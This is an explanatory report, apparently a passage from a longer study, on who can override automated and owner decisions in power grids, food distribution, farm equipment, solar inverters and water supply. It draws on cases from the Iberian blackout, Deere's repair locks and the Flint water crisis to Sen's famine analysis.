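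In the Iberian blackout, operators' actions and automatic schemes both worked as intended but did not prevent the collapse. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which pushed voltage up. Automatic schemes then cut off customers as designed, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage. The panel recommended studying automatic reactor switching in detail and improving alarm settings, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Red Eléctrica maintains that it did not fail.

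Spain has since given its operators more control through more automation. Many wind and solar plants used to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Since 17 March 2026, those that pass a test can follow Red Eléctrica's voltage instructions in real time. By late October, 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts had qualified, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026). A tracker that counted every rise in automation as a loss of human control would wrongly record this change as a loss.

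### Approve, supervise or stand aside

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches the human role in critical infrastructure to the speed and stakes of the decision. Its categories are useful, though they rest on argument rather than experiment. The time ranges below are rough estimates based on how long people need to react.

| Human role | If the person does nothing | Time needed | Example |
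|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each decision ("in the loop") | Nothing happens | Minutes or more per decision | Restoring supply after a failure |
| Supervises and can interrupt ("on the loop") | The action goes ahead | From tens of seconds, with a good alarm | Steady running of a pumping station |
| No routine role ("out of the loop") | The action goes ahead | None | Disconnecting a faulty power line |

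The second column matters most when the person is distracted. A bad proposal takes effect if a supervisor fails to stop it, whereas it can't go ahead without an approver's consent. But blocking decisions by default is also dangerous when the grid needs more power within five minutes.

Whether operators can approve each automated decision depends on their workload as well as their speed. Spending two minutes checking each of Britain's 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026 would have required more than nine desks staffed around the clock.

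A company can sometimes make supervision possible by adding a delay. If a supermarket's software places an order at noon and the warehouse starts packing at six, the manager has six hours to cancel it. A protective relay's action can't be delayed, so people have to control it beforehand through its settings. Sharma and Pursiainen call this being "in command", meaning that people set the machine's goals and limits. They would also put people in command during large failures, when conditions may be unlike anything in the software's training data.

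### How good are people at catching mistakes?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on over-reliance in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). People who use a mostly reliable aid tend to miss problems it doesn't flag, and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and novices do this, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. People monitor the aid less well when they have other tasks at the same time, as control room staff usually do.

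Rare errors are especially hard to catch. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target, a task somewhat like screening airport baggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

If supervisors of software behaved the same way, they would get worse at catching errors as the software improved. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent of proposals. The supervisor would then catch 70 per cent of the errors instead of 84 per cent, but missed errors would still fall from 1.6 per cent to 0.3 per cent of all proposals, so the service would be safer. A company could cite that fall as proof that oversight was working, even as its staff gradually lost the ability to oversee the software.

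In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that most people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and lets them blame front-line staff for the results. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start.

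Later work mostly accepts Green's evidence but is more hopeful about fixing the problem. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, access to relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2024) suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, much as democracies limit and check officials. Green's position is similar, since he also wants institutions to check whether human overseers are effective.

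Green wrote about government decisions in areas such as policing and welfare, where an official may never learn that a decision was wrong. A grid engineer often finds out within minutes, which should help her learn when to distrust the software. This feedback helps less with rare failures like Spain's, because even an experienced engineer may never have seen one.

### Planting errors to test the overseer

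*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, suggests sending overseers examples that they ought to flag and checking whether they do. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener reports them.

The result also helps to interpret the override share, which can be the same for good supervision and rubber-stamping. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, then:

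estimated share of bad proposals = override share ÷ share of planted errors caught

If a supervisor overrides 2 per cent of proposals and catches 10 per cent of the planted errors, then about 20 per cent of the proposals she sees are bad, and she lets most of the bad ones through. The estimate also assumes that she never overrules a good proposal by mistake.

The test needs enough planted errors to be informative. A supervisor who catches 18 out of 20 scores 90 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Planting many errors in a short time would distort the result, because people look harder when errors are common, as Wolfe and his colleagues found. A fair test would spread a few errors over months and combine the results for many supervisors. The company would also have to make sure that a planted error could never reach the pumps if the supervisor missed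 it.

A commenter on the forum post objected that the test will mostly contain failures that someone expected and could easily write down. It would also miss institutional reasons why oversight fails. A supervisor may spot an error but not act for fear of liability, or may report it correctly to an organisation that responds too slowly.

Extending the test would meet part of this objection. If the planted error starts a drill that ends only when someone has switched to the alternative, the result will reflect delays caused by slow managers and unclear rules. Fear of liability is harder to test, because nobody expects to be sued over a drill. Records of real incidents would be better evidence, especially the time between the first report of a problem and the first action. The objection also shows that the five conditions don't cover whether someone who could override a decision would do so.

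### When UNFI switched its systems off

United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American food distributor, is an example of an organisation that can stop its software but has only a limited alternative to it. It supplies about 250,000 products through 53 distribution centres and warehouses, and is the main distributor for Whole Foods, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Cyberattack Disrupts Operations at United Natural Foods* (2025).

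On 5 June 2025, UNFI discovered unauthorised activity on its network and took some systems offline to contain it. These included the systems that managed the fulfilment and distribution of customer orders, according to The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income*. UNFI judged it safer to work without them, and had the authority and the means to switch them off. It did not have to overrule a faulty decision by the software.

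Staff processed orders by hand, but deliveries fell and local news outlets showed empty shelves. On 13 June, UNFI (2025) said the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving again. It had not yet restored electronic ordering and still expected to use manual workarounds. Two days later it was receiving orders and delivering across North America, according to teiss. UNFI restored its core systems later that month. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company told regulators it had lost sales and faced higher costs.

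So UNFI had a manual fallback that kept some food moving for more than a week. How well it worked depends on how much food staff could ship by hand. The number of open centres doesn't measure that, because an open centre could be shipping only a third of its usual volume.

The volume matters because it determines how long shops can wait for the software to return. Suppose a shop holds *S* days' worth of stock and manual deliveries cover a fraction *f* of normal sales. The stock then lasts:

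days until the shelves are empty = *S* ÷ (1 − *f*)

Four days' stock lasts 5.7 days if staff can ship 30 per cent of the normal volume by hand, and ten days if they can ship 60 per cent. To get through an eight-day outage, the distributor has to ship at least half the normal volume. For milk, with perhaps two days' stock, it would have to ship three-quarters. Customers who buy extra because they see gaps on the shelves would shorten all these times.

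A fallback that nobody has tested may not work. After the Iberian blackout, several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local power plants failed, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. They finished restoring the Spanish transmission grid at about four the next morning. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

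### What the law requires

North American grid operators have the clearest authority to override automated decisions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that are binding in the United States and much of Canada. Its standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to keep their part of the grid reliable, by acting themselves or by instructing others. Power plants and local networks must obey these instructions unless they physically can't or doing so would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. They can't refuse on the grounds that an instruction conflicts with the price-based software's output.

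NERC's standards also partly cover the other conditions. Control room staff need a certificate of competence, and transmission operators must ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. If an operator loses its main control centre, it has up to two hours to bring its backup fully into use. These periods suit problems that develop over minutes or hours. In an event as fast as the Spanish collapse, the outcome would depend on equipment that engineers had set up beforehand.

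The EU's AI Act is more specific about software. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not ban fully automated operation.

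Article 14 covers time and alternatives in less detail. It sets no deadline for an intervention. A stop must leave the AI system in a safe state, but a system in that state may not be delivering any water. A supplier could therefore comply by providing a stop button even if pressing it would cut off water that the waterworks has to keep supplying.

The Act may also miss much of the relevant software. For water, gas, heating and electricity, it treats AI as high-risk only when it is a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect people or infrastructure but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Software that decides which power plants run could fall outside that description, because the grid depends on it. Food distribution is not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure.

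Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly limits government restrictions on computing, but it also regulates AI that controls critical infrastructure. An early version of the bill would have required companies to be able to disable the AI system and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a plan for running the facility without AI. The final law requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account, and companies can write it after the system is running. A company could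 therefore comply without showing that anyone can take manual control.

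## When can equipment makers and governments override owners?

Equipment makers and governments can override the decisions of a farm or waterworks without owning any of it, even if it keeps its manual controls and trained staff. An equipment maker may be able to lock the equipment, change its software or withhold the tools to repair it. A government may be able to order a plant to stay open, or take charge of a company, as Germany did with Rosneft's subsidiaries.

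### Tractors that only a dealer could fix

When a sensor on a modern tractor detects an emissions fault, the tractor's software may cut engine power until someone clears the fault. A replacement electronic part may not work until other software pairs it with the machine. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that John Deere makes the only tools that can do every electronic repair on its equipment, and that it used to supply them only to its authorised dealers. A farmer who owned a tractor outright could therefore still have to wait for a dealer to repair it during harvest.

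Sales figures understate this power. The advocacy group Farm Action estimates that Deere has nearly 35 per cent of the American farm machinery market (*John Deere expands reach into AI*, The Iola Register). That share adds about 1,225 points to the market's HHI, but the HHI was 10,000 for tools that could complete every electronic repair on a Deere tractor.

The FTC and five states sued Deere in January 2025. Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repairs because it doesn't directly provide them, according to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. But whoever supplies the software decides which workshops can finish a repair, even though dealers do the work and many of them are independent businesses.

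Deere has now agreed to two settlements. In one, reached in April 2026, it agreed to pay $99 million to farmers who brought a class action over the cost of dealer repairs. According to a report quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026), they would recover 26 to 53 per cent of the alleged overcharges, compared with a more usual 5 to 15 per cent. The class may have more than 200,000 members, so an equal split would give each less than $500 before legal costs.

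Each farmer's payment from the Deere settlement will depend on how many hours of dealer labour they paid for. But Koons (2026), in *Farmers have until Dec. 31 to file claims in Deere settlement*, quotes a repair campaigner who says most farmers know only their total bill. Farmers who do nothing receive no money and lose the right to sue over the same complaint. The judge has given preliminary approval and will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

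The second settlement, with the FTC and the states, does more to change who has control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 8 July, requires Deere to offer owners and independent workshops the same repair capabilities as its dealers for ten years. These include reprogramming parts, resetting electronic locks and restoring full power after an emissions fault. Deere has until 31 December 2026 to provide some of these capabilities, such as repairs without an internet connection. It admits no wrongdoing.

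The order becomes legally binding only when the judge signs it, although Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. The Iola Register still called the settlement "proposed" in September. In October the FTC and the US Department of Agriculture opened a wider inquiry into barriers to buying and repairing farm equipment, with comments due by 7 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *DE, CNH, CAT, AGCO Stocks Slump*.

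Even with the order in force, owners would depend on other companies' permission. Deere can charge for access on "fair and reasonable" terms, and its existing tool for owners costs $195 a year per machine, according to USAgNet's *John Deere Gets Access to Competitor Data in FTC Case*. An engine supplier identified in the order only as "Company A" must approve some of the repair functions for its engines, and Deere has to try to get that approval. The order also does not limit Deere's ability to change a machine's software remotely.

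Remote control can also help owners. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol and then found that someone had locked it remotely. Requiring the owner's consent for each lock would keep this protection, which a ban on remote locks would remove.

So far, few farmers use the new repair tool. Deere reports about a thousand daily users and struggles to make customers aware of the tool, according to a *Wired* article that Tsai quotes. As with overrides, low use doesn't show that the right is worthless, because a farmer may need it only once in several harvests.

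### Inverters that stopped working

A solar inverter converts the direct current from panels into the alternating current that a home or grid uses. If it stops, the household can't use the panels' power. In November 2024, some American homeowners found that their inverters had stopped and were displaying a message.

The inverters were made by Deye, a Chinese company that also supplies hardware and software to the American brand Sol-Ark. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, said the messages referred to exclusivity agreements. The affected units appear to have been Deye-branded inverters that reached the United States outside Sol-Ark's sales channel. If so, homeowners lost power from equipment they had paid for because of a contract between two companies.

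Accounts differ on who stopped the inverters. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered owners discounted replacements until the end of the year, according to *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* on the technology blog BornCity. Deye denied having remotely controlled the devices in any way. It told heise online that only a few inverters had displayed a message, all in the United States, according to *Photovoltaics*. BornCity later added a correction that no Sol-Ark inverters were affected.

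The blog also reported that inverters without an internet connection kept working. That suggests the connection mattered, but it doesn't prove that anyone at Deye sent a command. Software already on the inverter could have checked its location or registration online and then locked itself. The result would be the same for the homeowner, but to tell which happened, investigators would need to check the manufacturer's server logs for a command and the code the inverter was sold with for a built-in lock.

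There is no reliable count of the disabled inverters, so the case is little help in estimating how often this happens. But it shows that an owner can lose the use of a device because of a commercial dispute, without a cyberattack or a war.

### How much solar power can manufacturers reach?

The best-known estimate is that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, have remote access to 168 gigawatts of European solar capacity. The figure comes from a report by the consultancy DNV, cited by the trade magazine pv Europe. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which publicises the figure, represents the two companies' competitors. SolarPower Europe, the wider industry association that commissioned DNV, also recommends limiting control of the EU's solar systems from outside the EU in its *New report*.

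The German broadcaster DW reports that a handful of Chinese manufacturers have supplied hardware for more than 220 gigawatts in Europe. This larger figure measures hardware supplied instead, so it includes any inverter that the manufacturer can't reach because its owner never connects it to the internet. Neither figure measures what matters most for control, which is how much capacity a manufacturer could switch off without anyone else's approval.

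Continental Europe's grid operators hold reserves for a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. If solar panels were producing at half their capacity, switching off 6 gigawatts of capacity would use up those reserves. That is less than 4 per cent of the 168 gigawatts that Huawei and Sungrow can reportedly reach. The estimate assumes that the inverters all stop at once and that nothing else compensates. Neither company is known to have done anything like this.

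Companies outside China also have this reach. pv Europe lists seven brands with remote access to large amounts of capacity, including SMA of Germany and Fronius of Austria. Hackers could also take control of any of these companies' servers. Where the company is based still matters, because a court can more easily compel a manufacturer in its own country to explain what it did or to undo it.

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep remote access to inverters. Modern inverters need the connection to help stabilise the grid and take part in electricity markets, according to SolarQuarter's *ESMC Warns of Cybersecurity Risks in Europe's Solar Infrastructure* (2025). Manufacturers also use it to send updates that fix faults. Banning all remote access would therefore make the grid harder to run, so governments have mostly tried to limit who has that access.

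In November 2024, Lithuania passed one of the strictest limits on remote control, barring companies from countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The law applied to new installations from May 2025 and gave existing ones another year to comply. Owners can still buy Chinese inverters, but someone other than the Chinese manufacturer has to control the remote connection.

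The Lithuanian threshold leaves out homes, so a law like Lithuania's would not have protected the homeowners with Deye inverters. Twenty thousand houses with 10 kilowatts of solar each have as much capacity as a 200-megawatt solar farm, but each house is below the limit.

In September 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned operators of critical systems about products that send data to China or can be administered remotely from there. Operators must take the warning into account, but it isn't a ban. China doesn't allow remote control of devices in its networks, including the power grid, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*. In Europe, a server's location offers only limited protection. PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe* quotes DNV's finding that a server can operate European inverters even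 if its host doesn't follow EU law.

### Power plants ordered to stay open

Governments can override an owner openly by issuing an order. Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require a plant to generate electricity in an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generating capacity. Such an order differs from a system operator's routine instructions, which set how much a plant produces but don't stop its owner from closing it for good.

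On 23 May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered that the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan stay available, eight days before it was due to close. Consumers Energy owns most of the plant and runs it. The company had planned the closure for years with the approval of state regulators, and neither it nor MISO, the regional system operator, had asked for the order. A week later the department issued a similar order for two oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania, one day before they were due to close.

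Each order lasts up to 90 days, but the department can renew it. It renewed the Campbell order repeatedly, and by February 2026 the plant had stayed open more than eight months past its closing date. In December 2025 the department issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado. One covered Craig Unit 1 in Colorado, which was out of service with a broken valve, so its owners had to repair a unit they had meant to retire.

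Consumers Energy reported a net cost of about $80 million for Campbell by the end of September 2025, or roughly $600,000 a day. The company could not close the plant as it had decided to, but federal regulators let it recover the money from electricity customers across the northern and central parts of MISO's territory. These customers lived in several states. Many had no vote in Michigan, and none had a direct say in the order to keep the plant open.

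Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the orders in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. They argue that an emergency is sudden and specific, and that a planned closure isn't one. The department argues that demand is growing while reliable plants close, and that it doesn't have to wait for a blackout. The court had not ruled by the start of 2026, and a later decision could change the scope of the department's emergency authority.

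The government's orders took away the owner's right to close the Campbell plant but didn't change who made the hourly operating decisions. The department told MISO to dispatch the plant in the way that cost customers least, so the usual software still helped decide how much it produced.

### Meat plants and the 2020 order

The order on meat plants is harder to classify, because the owners wanted to keep the plants open. In April 2020, several large American slaughterhouses closed because of Covid-19 outbreaks, some under pressure from local health officials. On 28 April President Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. The order gave the agriculture secretary power to make meat and poultry companies keep operating, in line with federal health guidance.

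The agriculture department then wrote to companies and governors, but does not appear to have issued a binding order to any particular plant. Tyson's large pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, reopened on 7 May. By early June the department reported that slaughter was at least 95 per cent of its level a year earlier. Protective screens, testing and fewer absences would have raised output anyway, so it is unclear how much of the recovery the order caused.

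In practice, the order mostly put pressure on local health officials and workers. A House of Representatives subcommittee later found that Tyson's legal department had drafted a proposed version of the order, which the industry passed to the government. The subcommittee also counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at five large meat companies in the first year of the pandemic. Many of those infections came before the order or were unrelated to it, but workers faced the main risk of keeping plants open.

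The companies also hoped the order would help them in court. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods*, brought by the families of workers who died, Tyson argued that it had acted under federal direction. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2021. If the argument had succeeded, an order that looked like state control over owners would have strengthened the owners' legal position against their workers.

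### Thames Water and the threat of special administration

In England, the High Court can put a water company into special administration at the government's request if the company can't pay its debts or has seriously breached its main duties. An administrator then replaces the directors and keeps the water running until someone rescues the company or takes over its business. The shareholders still own the company but can't direct it.

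No water company has been through special administration. Ministers have used it only once, for an energy firm in 2021, according to City AM's *Thames Water creditors offer 'best and final' rescue funding deal*. That firm was Bulb, whose customers moved to Octopus Energy about a year later.

Thames Water came close to special administration in February 2025. It was six weeks from running out of cash when the High Court approved an emergency loan from its lenders. Reuters' *UK's Thames Water wins approval for R69.7-bn debt lifeline* (2025) reports that the judge thought special administration was the most likely alternative. Interest on the loan is 9.75 per cent, or about £290 million a year if Thames borrows the full £3 billion. The company was also paying its advisers about £210 million.

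The lenders now want to own the company. More than 100 of them, who hold about £17 billion of its debt, have formed a consortium called London & Valley Water. In June 2026 the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, said their plan did not do enough for customers or the environment. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister soon afterwards, has said nationalisation is the best solution. In July, Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026) reported the lenders might sue to recover their money if the state took control.

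Instead, the creditors improved their offer. They raised the share of debt they would write off from 30 to 40 per cent, or £6.4 billion, and a fund for fixing the company's problems from £858 million to £1.47 billion, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*. They also offered the government a "golden share", with a veto over major asset sales and foreign takeovers. In return, they want regulators to temporarily waive some penalties. The creditors made these concessions because of the threat of special administration, though nobody has used that power.

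At the start of December 2026, the regulator Ofwat was reviewing this plan and Thames was not in special administration. The lenders have agreed to provide another £2.4 billion, enough to keep the company running until autumn 2027, according to LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due*. The money also gives the lenders time. The government can refuse their plan, but if it took over sooner, it would have to fund the company itself and might face them in court.

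| | Campbell power plant | Meat plants | Special administration at Thames, if used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds title | Consumers Energy and minor co-owners | Meat companies | Shareholders |
| Who operates | Consumers Energy | Meat companies | Existing staff under an administrator |
| Who intervenes | Energy secretary | President and agriculture secretary | High Court, at the request of ministers or Ofwat |
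| How fast | Eight days before closure | Major plants reopened within weeks | After a court hearing |
| For how long | 90 days at a time, renewed into 2026 | No end date in the order | Until a rescue or transfer |
| Who pays | Electricity customers in several states | Companies for safety measures, workers through illness | The state at first, then possibly creditors and customers |

### Safeguard or another concentration of control?

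The case for such powers is that the best choice for an owner can be disastrous for other people. A lender may benefit from cutting off funding to a water company, but the company's customers can't wait for a new supplier. The same argument applies when software makes the choice. An energy secretary can order a plant to stay open whether a board or a program decided to close it, and a special administrator can switch off a program the directors installed.

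The opposing view is that these powers give one official power over assets with many separate owners, much as Idaho Power's remote switch gives one company power over many owners' irrigation pumps. The official may also misjudge the emergency or have other aims. The Trump administration openly wants to keep coal plants running. Its reliability concerns may still be valid, but that aim is a good reason for someone else to check them.

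Which view is right depends mainly on who decides whether there is an emergency. Ministers must persuade a judge before they can use special administration to take over. Under section 202(c), the secretary decides, and the owner or a state can go to court only afterwards. Leaving court review until later may be unavoidable when a grid could fail within hours, but the Campbell closure had been public for years.

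An end date protects owners and customers only if renewing the order is hard. If a court needs a year to hear a challenge, a 90-day order would expire before the ruling, but four orders in a row would cover almost the whole year. If each renewal required new evidence from the system operator, and a court's approval after the second, the secretary could still act quickly but the temporary power would not become permanent. An official who can charge the costs to customers in other states also has less reason to stop renewing the order.

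Manufacturers face fewer of these limits than governments do. Outside places with rules like Lithuania's, a company that can lock an inverter can usually do so without an emergency, a judge's approval or an end date, under terms the buyer may never have read. Competition law did restrain Deere, but the settlement came 18 months after the FTC sued, which is longer than a growing season. A legal duty to get the owner's consent, except for urgent safety fixes, would bring manufacturers closer to the standard that governments have to meet.

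A government order also works only if someone can carry it out. The Campbell order worked because Consumers Energy still had the staff to run the plant. A court order to restart a locked inverter would achieve little if only a foreign manufacturer outside the court's jurisdiction could unlock it.

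## Does losing control lead to shortages of food, water or power?

A locked inverter leaves its owner without power even when the sun is shining and the panels work. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines often happen in a similar way, when people cannot get food that is nearby. His *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981) observes that many famines happen without any significant fall in food per head. In his account, famine depends on whether people can get food by legal means, such as growing it, buying it with what they earn or own, or claiming it from the state. He calls this ability an entitlement.

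### Hunger in a town with enough rice

Suppose a town receives 1,000 kilograms of rice a day, and 100 farm labourers and 100 factory workers buy all of it. Each earns 10 rupees a day and spends it all on rice, so the price is 2 rupees a kilogram and everyone takes home 5 kilograms, twice what a family needs. Then a war begins, the factory raises wages, and its workers spend 50 rupees each, eating some of the extra rice and storing the rest. Total spending rises from 2,000 to 6,000 rupees, and the price triples to 6 rupees a kilogram. A labourer's 10 rupees now buy less than 2 kilograms, although the town has as much rice as before.

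A poor harvest could leave him just as hungry:

| What changed | Rice on sale (kg) | Price (rupees per kg) | Each labourer buys (kg) | Each factory worker buys (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Factory workers spend five times as much | 1,000 | 6 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Supply falls by two-thirds | 333 | 6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Supply falls by a third and factory workers spend three times as much | 667 | 6 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

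The price and the labourer's hunger are the same in the last three rows, so you can't tell the cause from either, but the remedy depends on it. If the factory workers' spending caused the hunger, the government could give each labourer another 20 rupees. The price would rise to 8 rupees a kilogram, but he could buy 3.75 kilograms. If supply has fallen by two-thirds, the same gift would get him 2.5 kilograms and leave each factory worker with 0.8, because there isn't enough rice for everyone.

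Neighbours can also fare very differently in the same famine. *Poverty and Famines*, a London Review of Books review of Sen's book of that name, explains that a sharecropper is better placed than a labourer when food prices jump, because he is paid in food. If the harvest falls by a fifth and the price triples, the sharecropper loses a fifth of his rice and the labourer loses two-thirds of his.

The labourer has not lost any right to make decisions. He never had a say over the price of rice, but his wage used to be enough to buy it. People can therefore run short without losing control, and a measure of who makes decisions would not show that they were in danger.

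### What happened in Bengal?

Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. He calculated that Bengal had at least 9 per cent more food per head that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. In his account, wartime spending and speculation pushed prices beyond what rural labourers could pay.

Critics think supply fell much further than Sen allowed. They argue that little rice was left over from 1942 and that officials had overestimated the harvest that December. Grain traders held a similar view at the time and profited from it. In *Entitlement, Shortage and the 1943 Bengal Famine*, the historian Mark Tauger (2003) points out that Sen's harvest figures were forecasts and cites research stations where a fungal disease had badly damaged the crop.

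The harvest figures may never be good enough to show how large the shortfall was, but a shortfall would not explain who died. The authorities and employers arranged cheap rice for many industrial workers in Calcutta, while destitute villagers died on the city's streets. The last row of the table, which combines less rice with more unequal spending, may be closest to what happened.

### When officials take the grain

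People were in charge throughout the Bengal famine, and some of their decisions made it worse. Officials removed boats and rice from coastal districts because they feared a Japanese invasion, and neighbouring provinces restricted grain exports.

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 is stronger evidence that human control does not guarantee food. Estimates of the death toll range from about 16 million to 45 million. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that rural areas that produced more food per head had higher death rates. They blame a procurement system that could not adjust when the harvest fell short of expectations.

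A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two villages need 60 tonnes of grain each. Planners expect harvests of 100 and 70 tonnes, so they set quotas of 40 and 10. Both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected, at 80 and 56 tonnes, but the quotas stay the same. The more productive village keeps 40 tonnes and is 20 short, while the other keeps 46 and is 14 short. Together they grow 136 tonnes, more than the 120 they need.

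The quota worked like a badly designed computer program. It was based on an old forecast, and the villagers who could see the real harvest had no power to override it.

Sen later argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because a government that has to face voters and critics will act to prevent one. If accountability protects people in this way, removing it should put their basic supplies at greater risk.

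### Flint's water

Flint, Michigan, lost much of its local democracy before its water became unsafe. It is a majority-Black city where over 40 per cent of residents live in poverty, according to *Vicarious structural racism and infant health disparities in Michigan*. State law allowed the governor to appoint an emergency manager for a city in financial trouble, and the Sixth Circuit's *Phillips, et al. v. Snyder, et al* (2017) describes the manager's powers as extensive. Michigan's voters repealed an earlier version of the law in 2012, but a new act brought it back a month later, according to Fortune (2016).

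Flint had long bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit. The city council voted 7–1 to join a new regional pipeline, subject to approval by the emergency manager, Ed Kurtz (WFNT's *Flint City Council Approves Plans to Join Pipeline*). The city needed another source until the pipeline was ready, and Fortune reports that Kurtz chose the Flint River to save money. On 25 April 2014 Flint began supplying river water without treating it to prevent pipe corrosion. The water was 19 times as corrosive as Detroit's, and lead from the pipes got into people's homes, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Guertin, et al. v. State of Mich., et al* (2019).

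*Guertin* also records that less than two weeks before the switch, the treatment plant's water quality supervisor told state regulators that he lacked the staff and resources to monitor the water. He wrote that if the plant sent any out in the next couple of weeks, it would be against his direction. The court was deciding only whether the residents' lawsuit could continue, so it took their allegations as true. One judge, dissenting in part, thought two of the managers had simply relied on expert advice.

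General Motors stopped using Flint's river water in October 2014 because of concerns that it was corroding parts, according to the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *Flint Water Crisis Report*. In January 2015 the state gave its own employees in Flint bottled water and coolers. But residents had to take and pay for the city's water unless they had an approved well or spring, so they could not make the city change course by leaving the water system.

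On 23 March 2015 the council voted to return to Detroit's water, with one member against, but Gerald Ambrose, by then the emergency manager, had the final say. In a statement published by the City of Flint (2015), he called the vote "incomprehensible", said the water met all state and federal standards, and objected to sending Detroit more than $12 million a year. Of the five conditions for an override, the council had a warning, an alternative supply and plenty of time, but it clearly lacked authority. Flint returned to Detroit's water on 16 October, almost seven months after the vote.

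The county had 91 cases of Legionnaires' disease and 12 deaths over the summers of 2014 and 2015, compared with 6 to 13 cases a year and no deaths from 2009 to 2013, according to *Interactive Effects of Copper Pipe, Stagnation, Corrosion Control, and Disinfectant Residual*. The 2015 outbreak came after the council's vote, so an earlier return might have prevented some of those cases. The share of children with raised blood lead rose from 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2013 to about 7 per cent a year later. *Children's Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan (USA)* compares the same quarter because lead levels peaked every summer, even before the switch.

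Local control might not have prevented the switch. The council wanted the pipeline, and in March 2015 the elected mayor also opposed going back to Detroit, as CBS News (2015) reported. A state task force found the state's environmental department primarily responsible for the contamination, according to Michigan Public (2016), and the department might have given an elected mayor the same bad advice. But if the council's vote had been binding, it would have ended the exposure sooner.

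Fortune counts seven Michigan cities or school districts that came under this kind of management from 2011. A tracker that recorded only the loss of local control would have flagged all seven. It would also have needed the supervisor's warning about the treatment plant to show which one was about to have a water crisis.

### The price of power in Texas

In Texas, people overrode an automated price during a shortage that had already begun. When Winter Storm Uri hit in February 2021, almost half of the state's generating equipment froze and stopped working. The grid can run at 59.4 hertz or below for only nine minutes before it fails. On the morning of 15 February it ran at that level for just over four minutes, and the system operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had to order widespread blackouts to keep it from failing. Without them, Texas could have lost all power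 for weeks or months, according to the Supreme Court of Texas in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024).

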